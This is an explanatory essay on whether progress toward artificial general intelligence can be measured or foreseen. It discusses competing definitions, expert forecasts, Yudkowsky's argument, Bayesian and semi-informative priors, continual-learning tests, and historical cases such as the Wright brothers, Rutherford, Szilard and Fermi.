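# Can we tell how close an AI system is to general capability before it gets there?

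## What would it mean to know how close a system is?

General capability is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It means that one AI system can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as people. An early definition dates from 1997, and Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on its history. Goertzel wanted a phrase to distinguish the old ambition of a thinking machine from programs that did only one thing, such as play backgammon. Several of the largest AI companies now aim to build AGI, but they disagree about how far off it is. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached it, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A month later Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected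 it in two to three years.

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write, reason and operate other software. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions and work out the goal. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

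Jaggedness means being far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a blog post by a professor of entrepreneurship, gives a good example. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console on its first attempt, apparently without any public instructions. The same model wrote a research paper that had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because it responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

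### Close to what?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a stricter definition based on tasks. Its primer *AGI* defines the term as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at the level of an expert, including projects that take months.

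*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on human psychology rather than jobs. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It gives equal weight to ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing new memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. The list follows a theory that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence testing.

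A system that cannot form lasting memories starts every session with only its training and whatever notes it is given. Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5, OpenAI's frontier model of August 2025, in roughly this condition, because it earned no points for storing new memories. If a later system had the same defect but used notes well enough to beat people at most paid work, it would be AGI by OpenAI's charter. It would not meet the psychological definition until its memory was repaired. Conversely, a system with the all-round abilities of an educated adult but no professional expertise would satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues, who say they are measuring human-level AI and not “economy-level AI”. It would fall well short of METR's bar.

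Profit is a cruder measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had trained them for directly. By this definition the remaining distance to AGI is zero, but that doesn't tell someone when machines will be able to do her job.

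Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took a stylised claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The economic family left it undecided because evidence that machines had replaced workers was lacking. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. But Aguilera Briones seems right to say of three prominent definitions: “These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities.” Even the phrase “better than the average human at cognitive tasks” doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets.

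### Years, discoveries, tasks and computing power

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may state the distance to it in different units. They may use years, missing discoveries, the share of human tasks that machines can already do, or the computing power that training would take. Converting between these units requires further information, which is usually what the dispute is about.

DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has estimated the distance to AGI in both years and breakthroughs. In December 2025, in an Axios interview published as *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he put AGI “5 to 10 years away” and guessed that it would take one or two more breakthroughs on the level of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported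 him again saying “one or two more breakthroughs”. By May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 possible. In October, in Mint's profile *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he said two to three years.

In ten months, Hassabis's expected date moved from between 2030 and 2035 to 2028 or 2029. His list of unsolved problems changed much less. In April it still included continual learning, memory and reasoning, as Tom's Guide noted in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He seems to have changed his view of the pace, and Axios attributed the shorter estimate to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. The estimate is also not purely a measurement, since Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay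 attention.

We can't convert "two discoveries away" into years without knowing how often such discoveries are made. Two discoveries would take one year at a rate of two a year, but thirty years at a rate of one every fifteen. The record of AI does not settle the rate. AlphaGo's victory and the Transformer came little more than a year apart, in 2016 and 2017. But when Hassabis looked for examples of the right size at the end of 2025, he went back eight years to find them, which suggests that such discoveries don't happen every year. The rate may also change. METR points out that systems short of AGI could automate a good part of AI research, in which case the last discovery might take far less time than the one before it.

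Counting tasks looks more promising, because the scale has a defined end. *agi (disambiguation)* quotes an "employment test" proposed by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. But some percentage points may be harder to gain than others. If machines can do 90% of jobs, the rest might take months if they need only more of the same training, or decades if they all depend on one ability that nobody knows how to build. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same warning about their own scale. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, which the total would not show.

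Measuring the distance to AGI in computing power makes sense only to someone who thinks that more computing power will be enough to reach it. METR describes a split between people who expect a few more years of scaling (training larger models with more computing power and data) to produce AGI and people who think it needs fundamentally new approaches. If scaling is enough, the distance can be converted into years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs a training run a thousand times larger than today's, and that the largest runs grow fourfold each year. AGI is then about five years away, since five fourfold increases multiply to 1,024. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed along the way. If AGI depends on a discovery that hasn't been made, there is no such multiple to calculate from.

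### Estimating, recognising, agreeing

When people argue over whether anyone will see AGI coming, they may be asking any of three questions. Can anyone estimate beforehand how far away it is? Can anyone recognise it when it arrives? And can enough people agree on either to act together?

Predicting an event is a different problem from recognizing it when it happens. Nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, but everyone in the city knows when one strikes. Economists often confirm that a recession has started only months later, after many firms have already acted on their own guesses.

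AGI may be hard to recognize even after it arrives, unlike an earthquake, which is hard to predict but impossible to miss. *agi (disambiguation)* argues that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not something “where you either have it or you don't”, so some company will declare that it has arrived and everyone else will argue over whether it counts. There is no accepted test to settle the argument. *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, in Information Age, reports that the researcher Toby Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test, because of the “general” in the name.

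Even with better measurement, people might not agree on how close a system is. Aguilera Briones borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea that competent speakers disagree indefinitely about some words because those words are used to praise as well as describe. "Intelligence" has at least some features of such a word. If it is one, more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself settle what to call them. Interests also make agreement harder, since contracts, company valuations and regulations may all depend on when someone can declare "AGI". An engineer inside a laboratory could therefore estimate the distance correctly, and recognise general capability when it arrives, but still fail to persuade anyone whose cooperation a precaution would need.

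### Three shapes the path might take

How much warning there is also depends on how progress runs between here and general capability.

Progress toward general capability might be steady, with abilities rising more or less together at a pace that forecasters can extrapolate from past measurements. People who expect scaling to be enough usually picture something like this. It is the easiest case to forecast, because the threshold could be seen coming years ahead, and errors would come mostly from disagreement about where it lies.

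Progress might instead come in separate steps, with a wait before each discovery and a jump in capability after it. Observers can see each step once someone has taken it, but they can't tell how close a system is unless they know how many steps are left. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial list of open problems: abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, spatial memory, hallucination, and continual learning. Based on this list, they judged in October 2025 that a full score was unlikely within a year. This is a sensible use of the list, because several unsolved hard problems are a reason to think general capability is more than a few months away. Once they are all solved, though, nobody can tell from the list whether other problems remain.

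A system might also have nearly everything it needs except one piece, whose arrival lets the rest work at full strength. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. They do not predict this outcome, but their comparison shows how it could happen. For example, a model might have nine strong abilities but no lasting memory, until someone adds a module that keeps adjusting the model in light of experience. On their scale, this would add ten points at most. In practice, it could turn a tool that needs a fresh briefing for every task into a system that keeps getting better at its job for months. Careful testers would know in advance that memory was missing and could prepare for its arrival, but they would have no idea when it would come.

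Workarounds can make a system seem closer to general capability than it is. Developers compensate for models' missing memory by feeding them very long texts, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who mistake such fixes for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

The three paths can look alike for a long time. In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total on the psychological scale more than doubled, while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. Someone watching only the total would see steady progress and not notice that the ability to store memories was still missing.

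### Plans that wait for a sign

How close a system is would matter less if safety work went ahead at full strength regardless, but some plans postpone part of it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company will need to develop new alignment techniques (methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend) as its models become more powerful, along with tests that show when current techniques are failing. OpenAI's *Our principles*, published in 2026, says the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to make sure that serious problems are sufficiently solved "before proceeding further". These plans suit steady progress better than progress that depends on a single missing piece, because once that piece is found, the models that would have prompted the safety work may already be the dangerous ones.

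OpenAI's 2018 charter went further and included a numerical threshold. OpenAI feared that a late race towards AGI would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which someone has to estimate. Anyone relying on Hassabis's public estimates would have seen no reason to act in December 2025. By October 2026, they would have found the condition almost met, with two or three years left for any safety work not yet started.

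## Why might the number of remaining steps stay unknown until the last one?

OpenAI's promise to stop competing two years before AGI works only if someone can tell when those two years begin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2017 essay that almost nobody could tell. He was answering people who wanted to postpone safety research until AGI was closer. The essay is best known for comparing AGI to a fire with no alarm, but part of its argument is about counting the steps that remain.

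### Counting the pieces of an unfinished puzzle

To say that AGI is decades away, a forecaster would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each will be to find. Yudkowsky thought that people were unlikely to understand this before they had finished the puzzle. AI researchers have nothing like a jigsaw's box, which shows the finished picture and states the number of pieces, so they can't count how many are left. Anyone who confidently says that AGI is near lacks the same knowledge, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't say when it would arrive either.

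Yudkowsky also argued that progress depends on the best-informed group in a field, not the average expert, because the people with the most knowledge and the best ideas finish an invention. A typical researcher asked about AGI relies on her own knowledge, and she sees more gaps than the leading group does. Even the leaders can be badly wrong, as he illustrated with the Wright brothers and Enrico Fermi. One early critic replied that the lack of any public sign of AGI is still weak evidence that nobody has built it in secret. That's true, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much the leading groups publish.

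Yudkowsky's other premise is that AI research would feel about as hard two years before AGI as thirty years before it. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go for one computer science graduate with current tools to do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five. Tools improve that quickly, but an engineer at the frontier never notices her job getting easier, because nobody pays her to do what a graduate student can do in a week. She moves on to the next hard problem, so she can't judge how close AGI is by how hard her work feels.

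Yudkowsky concluded from this that after the next breakthrough, people will be roughly as uncertain as before about how many more they need, and that this will probably continue until very near the end.

The premises are good reasons to distrust an expert who judges how many steps remain by her own sense of difficulty. But they don't quite support the conclusion, which requires that completing a step teaches people almost nothing about how many are left. Even without the box, someone doing a jigsaw usually learns something about how many pieces are left as the picture fills in.

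### Problems that give no sense of distance

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives a reason why we might learn so little from finding a piece. He starts from a distinction that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, drew in 1973 between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a clear goal, a known set of moves and a test for whether a solution works. An ill-structured problem lacks these, and part of the work is deciding what the problem is. For example, we have to decide whether the aim of climate policy is to cut carbon or to live with the consequences of climate change before we can say whether a new flood barrier in Venice counts as progress.

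Some problems also need an insight before any attempt at them can succeed. One such problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Someone could try a thousand arrangements before noticing that every domino must cover one black square and one red one, and that the two missing corners were the same colour. The board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. The insight looks like a small step afterwards, but the failed attempts gave no sign that it was near.

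Roitblat thinks building general intelligence is an ill-structured problem. We have no way to measure how close we are, and some apparent progress may lead to dead ends. A missing discovery may have no partly working version before it is made. He doubts that researchers will be able to check off the necessary capabilities one by one, and suggests that once they have the necessary insights, general intelligence may be only a small step away.

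The checkerboard is an extreme case, because a single insight solves the whole problem. Language models improved gradually, and people found them useful long before anyone at OpenAI claimed AGI, so at least some of the necessary abilities exist in partly working form. Roitblat also wrote that the models couldn't solve insight problems that had no known answer, but according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems have since helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His point about measurement still holds, because a system could improve at everything anyone measures while lacking an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

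### Three beliefs about the number of steps

We can use a simple model to see when a discovery should change someone's estimate of how many steps are left. Suppose AGI takes N steps and researchers have completed m of them, so R = N − m remain. Nobody knows N, but after each step everyone can see that AGI hasn't arrived, so N must be larger than m. A person's beliefs about R should then depend on her prior, which is what she believed about N at the start.

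She might think that every step has a 20% chance of being the last. The probability that AGI takes exactly n steps is then 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/0.2 = 5 steps. After one step without AGI, each later step still has a 20% chance of being the last, so she expects five more. Her estimate is the same after six steps without AGI, or sixty, which is Yudkowsky's conclusion in its purest form.

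Now suppose she is sure that AGI takes between one and ten steps, and thinks each total equally likely. She starts out expecting 5.5 steps. After six steps without AGI, one to four remain, with an average of 2.5. She still can't say whether the next step will be the last, but her estimate is smaller and more precise. If nine steps go by without AGI, she will know that the tenth is the last.

Someone with hardly any idea of the scale of the problem might instead use a prior in which the probability of needing at least n steps is 1/n. This gives a 10% chance of needing ten steps or more and a 1% chance of needing a hundred or more. The average of this distribution is infinite, so it's better to look at the median. Once m steps have failed to produce AGI, the probability that at least r remain is:

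P(R ≥ r) = P(N ≥ m + r) / P(N ≥ m + 1) = (m + 1) / (m + r)

At the start there is an even chance that a single step will be enough. If six steps have not been enough, there is an even chance that seven more will be, since the probability that at least eight remain is 7/14. Each completed step adds one to the median number remaining. Similarly, a walker who expected the village to be around the next bend, but has gone around six bends without seeing it, should conclude that she is probably on a long road.

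| Prior belief about the total | Steps left, at the start | Steps left, after six | Chance that the next step is the last, at the start | The same chance, after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step has a 20% chance of being the last | 5 (mean) | 5 (mean) | 20% | 20% |
| Any total from 1 to 10 is equally likely | 5.5 (mean) | 2.5 (mean) | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of needing at least n steps is 1/n | 1 (median) | 7 (median) | 50% | 12.5% |

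So Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only for some prior beliefs. It is exactly right under the geometric prior. Under the 1/n prior it is too optimistic, because the end seems further away after each discovery. It is wrong under the uniform prior, because that prior limits the total number of discoveries. If someone has good reason to think that AGI takes at most ten discoveries, they can see that each one brings them closer. Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that anyone has such a limit, but he didn't show that nobody could.

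The model also assumes that people learn from each step only that it wasn't the last. In practice they learn more. A new system may fail in a way that reveals work nobody had foreseen, or one method may do a job that everyone expected to need three.

### A die, and sixty-four years without AGI

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated the geometric case with someone rolling a twenty-sided die until she gets a 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and before every roll, including the last, she expects to need 20 more. She knows in advance that her final forecast will be badly wrong, since she will need only one more roll, but she can't correct it because she doesn't know which forecast will be the final one. The commenter's point was that her reasoning is sound despite this error.

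The arrival of AGI may have a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of arrival is the same in every period and waiting brings no sign that it is near. An expert who has been saying "twenty years away" for decades may therefore have been reasonable all along. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on a particular number is in a similar position, but she knows that her chance is one in twenty on each roll. She can work out that she has about a 40% chance of finishing within ten rolls, and prepare for that. The expert can't do the same calculation because nobody knows the chance of AGI arriving in each period.

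In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to estimate the chance of AGI while ignoring nearly everything people know about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI still didn't exist. He then asked what this person should believe about the years ahead.

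One answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If each year has the same unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). This is the same as the 1/n prior in the table, with years in place of steps. With 64 failures by 2020, the chance for the following year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20%. Davidson rejects this because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

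He keeps the method but starts from a lower chance. Suppose the chance of success on the first trial was 1/F. After n failed trials, his formula gives the chance for the next one:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (F + n/v)

The value v, which he calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives an example in which the chance of success starts at 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The chance then drops to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

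Davidson chose a first-year chance of AGI of about 1/300 after looking at how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken. With v set to 1, the annual chance after 64 years of failure was 1/364, only slightly lower than at the start, which implies about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The walker's problem appears here too, because the wait for even odds of AGI rose from 299 years in 1956 to another 363 years in 2020.

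Counting each calendar year as one trial doesn't account for the field's faster growth now, so Davidson also counted a trial as each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both versions give higher chances because each recent year contains more of these trials. Combining the versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

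A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a spread of probabilities over the total effort needed, and that someone can judge whether the spread is reasonable without believing in the trials. This seems right, but it means the answer depends heavily on the starting chance, which he chose by judgement.

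Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. For the first few decades, these models gave a much lower chance of AGI in any given year than his simple model did. Later, the two kinds of model gave estimates within a factor of two of each other. This is because the sequential models don't include how many steps are already complete, so once enough time has passed for researchers to have finished most of them, there might be only one left.

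Davidson's 8% is not a full forecast. It deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which he acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. He warns that this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of 2021 were obviously far from AGI. It could also make his probabilities for 2026 too low.

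### People who name the missing pieces

Researchers say what is missing, and some think the list is short. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) looked at the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points under the psychological definition of AGI, which Khoja had helped to write. For each gap, they asked whether closing it would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024 (which work through a problem at length before answering), or a change on the scale of the Transformer.

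Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close almost all of the gaps. Visual processing was one of the two largest, but models were improving at it quickly. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. The case is weaker for intuitive physics. When researchers at Meta asked models whether the events in a video were physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix this too, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. They may be right, but a score near chance gives them no trend to extrapolate.

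The other large gap was continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience over weeks and months and retain it. Khoja and Hiscott thought this needed a breakthrough, though probably no bigger than the one behind reasoning models. By their count, only one large step remained. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

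Yudkowsky thought nobody would have this kind of knowledge before the end. If it's reliable, the uniform prior is a better guide than the die.

The number of gaps may differ from the number of steps needed to close them. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that two of the gaps share a cause. Models do worse than most people on a visual IQ test, but the best ones score 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when the same puzzles are described in text. So the apparent weakness in reasoning may be a weakness in seeing, and one improvement might close both gaps. A single gap, such as continual learning, could also turn out to need several separate discoveries.

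### What has happened to the list since

It's hard to say how much of the list is finished by its own criteria. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no later model. In an undated note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his original dates.

Continual learning has had more attention. In January 2026, Kantrowitz quoted Demis Hassabis as saying that the problem "has not been cracked yet" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) described an unusually direct test. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening part of an obscure and complicated board game up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth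 of their games would count. An expert human reached 20 of the 21 objectives. The models stayed far below that and hardly improved from the first game to the last. Newer models beat those of a year earlier only because they started from a higher score.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, and they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. This suggests that the models were better at using lessons than at working them out themselves. It also shows how much the result depends on the help they get, and Epoch AI warns that a different setup might bring out more learning.

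ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), published the same month, points the other way. It followed five models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, through 134 real-world tasks for up to 12 hours, and all of them improved with time. The curve fitted to Opus 4.8's scores rises from about 0.30 after one hour to about 0.51 after twelve, and levels off at 0.55.

The two results may not conflict, because a model can get better at a task during one long session without keeping anything for the next. Khoja and Hiscott wanted memory that lasts for weeks or months, and neither test runs that long. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses "continual learning" more loosely, to mean carrying a lesson from one level of a game to the next. By that standard, someone could announce that the missing capability had been achieved even though the model still kept nothing from one day to the next.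 Both July tests also came before GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the gap has closed since.

Experts who agree that continual learning is missing still disagree about how long it will take to develop. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that nobody would solve the problem within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Some observers wondered whether Anthropic knew something that the rest of the field didn't. Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed group applies here, with the added difficulty that several people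 who could reasonably be counted in that group disagreed.

*Continual Learning*, a blog post about the psychological definition, goes too far in concluding that this one gap makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. People can put rough odds on discoveries they don't yet know how to make, as Khoja did. But identifying the gap hasn't led even the people who build these systems to agree on a date.

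### Have such lists been complete before?

Finishing a list of missing abilities doesn't prove that the list was complete. If past lists had usually been complete, we would have good reason to trust the current ones, but nobody seems to have checked this systematically, so the evidence is indirect.

Lists of what current AI systems still lack overlap only in part. Hassabis, in Kantrowitz's interview, named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (the text a model can take into account at once), and long-term planning. A month later, Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reported that he also wanted to fix the jaggedness of current models. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes planning and continual learning but adds learning from video, data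 efficiency, generalization and reliability. Continual learning is on every list, but most of the other items aren't, and "generalization" is so broad that it could require any number of discoveries.

People also disagree about how much of the work is already done. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI. Another estimate from 2025, which Roitblat cites as an example of overconfidence, was 88%. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He is more optimistic than most about the problem everyone names, which is that neural networks lose old knowledge as they learn. He calls this "totally curable", but thinks far more work remains beyond solving it.

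Neural network researchers once knew exactly what they lacked. Roitblat recounts that they could train networks with a single layer and knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems, but nobody knew how to train those. Anyone who had put a training method for them at the top of a list of missing steps would have been right. Researchers eventually found one, called backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error.

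But once researchers could train these networks, they found that teaching a small one something new made it abruptly lose what it had learned before. Transformer notes that they first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" more than 35 years ago, and it is a large part of why continual learning is still on the lists. The earlier list was correct, but completing it exposed another item that was harder to see until someone had a network to train.

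Another reason to doubt lists based on human psychology is that intelligence tests are designed to compare people with each other. Roitblat points out that the tests are built on the assumption that the person being tested has human intelligence. An ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree doesn't help distinguish one adult from another, so psychologists could easily have missed it in a century of testing. A machine might lack such an ability. The psychological definition partly guards against this because it also covers things that almost everyone can do, such as telling whether the events in a video could really happen, but it includes only the abilities that someone thought to test.

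## Did the builders of earlier technologies know how close they were?

Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi as inventors who didn't know how close they were to success. Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother Orville achieved it two years later. Fermi doubted in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and ran one in 1942. Both stories are roughly true, but both men understood the remaining work better than the stories suggest. Some other inventors thought they were closer than they were, and others judged it correctly.

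### One remark, three versions

In the summer of 1901 the Wrights tested a large glider on the sand hills of North Carolina. It produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they went home discouraged. Nobody can be sure what Wilbur then said about the prospects for flight, because the surviving versions all date from after the brothers had flown. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* includes his confession that he told Orville man would not fly for fifty years. *Not within a Thousand Years* reproduces another of his accounts, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. The versions agree that Wilbur was pessimistic, but they are too imprecise to show how far off his forecast was.

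A few weeks later, in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a talk to the Western Society of Engineers, Wilbur was more precise. He divided the obstacles to flight into building wings, powering the machine, and balancing and steering it in the air. He thought engineers had more or less solved the first two, which left only balance and steering, in the same season that he supposedly said flight was fifty years away. Once somebody worked that out, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

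That list was a much better guide than the date, but it was too short. Wilbur already suspected that the published tables of lift contained errors, and that winter the brothers tested small wings in a homemade wind tunnel to produce their own tables. They later found that nobody had a usable theory of propellers, so they had to work one out. Over the next two years, they put much of their effort into wings and power, which Wilbur had told the engineers were largely solved.

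Octave Chanute, an older engineer who had watched some of the 1901 flights, assured the Wright brothers that their results were the best anyone had achieved. But when he introduced Wilbur's talk, 27 months before the first powered flight, he offered only "some hope" that man would eventually fly, at least for limited purposes.

People further from the work knew much less. In October 1903 the *New York Times* guessed that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wrights flew sixty-nine days later. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, their aeroplane could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, but the press and public still didn't know. According to an editor's note to a letter from Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright, the French aviation patron Ernest Archdeacon told the Aero Club de France two years later that he increasingly doubted that the Wrights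 had been the first to fly. Smithsonian Magazine attributes such doubts to the brothers' secrecy. Fred Kelly, their authorised biographer, thought secrecy was an excuse, and argued in *They Wouldn't Believe* that journalists couldn't accept that men had flown.

Wilbur Wright kept making predictions after 1901, although he claimed that year had cured him of it. In a 1908 letter to Octave Chanute, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. In 1906, Archdeacon and two other aviation enthusiasts had predicted that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months, and they were badly wrong. We can't test Wilbur's forecast, because his rivals watched him fly in August 1908 and no longer had to work independently. Still, Wilbur, who had done the work, had a better idea of its size than the three enthusiasts did, which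 fits Yudkowsky's view that only the best-informed group can judge how far away a technology is.

### Moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is the usual example of an expert who dismissed nuclear power just before it arrived. In September 1933 he warned people who hoped to get power from transforming atoms that such expectations were "the merest moonshine", according to a *Nature* report quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011).

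In 1933 Rutherford was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it released, and Backreaction compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. He was not talking about fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that drives a reactor. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of fission in 1938, after his death. In a fuller newspaper version of his remarks, reproduced on the quotation page *Ernest Rutherford*, he rules out useful energy "in this way" but allows that the knowledge might be of practical value some day. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also feared that people might release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace.

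Rutherford's judgement was correct for the method he knew. According to Europhysics News (2011), his claim is true of a single reaction, but a chain reaction changes the situation. Newspaper readers were more likely than Rutherford to mistake the only known method for the only possible one.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed when he read about the speech. That autumn he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. Eighty doublings would split about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. But he didn't know which element would do it. He patented the idea, assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and spent years on elements that didn't work. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any need to maintain the patent. That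 same month, Hahn and Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant the uranium nucleus had split.

This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the moonshine story. Szilard had known exactly what was missing for five years, but he gave up looking for it the same month someone else found it.

### Fermi's ten per cent

The story of Fermi's doubts comes from Szilard, who told it years later. Early in 1939, soon after news of fission reached America, Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Fermi thought there was only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When a colleague asked him what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent.

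That was a reasonable estimate of something nobody had measured, but within weeks physicists in Paris and New York, including Fermi, had detected the extra neutrons. Fermi then spent most of the next four years trying to build a reactor. Yudkowsky also believed that as late as 1940 Fermi had said nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admitted he had lost the source.

By late 1942 Fermi could measure how close he was. His team was stacking graphite and uranium in layers under the stands of a football stadium in Chicago. What mattered was a number that physicists call k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Below 1, every chain dies out. At 1, it sustains itself. If k is 0.9, a single fission leads on average to a total of

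1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 fissions.

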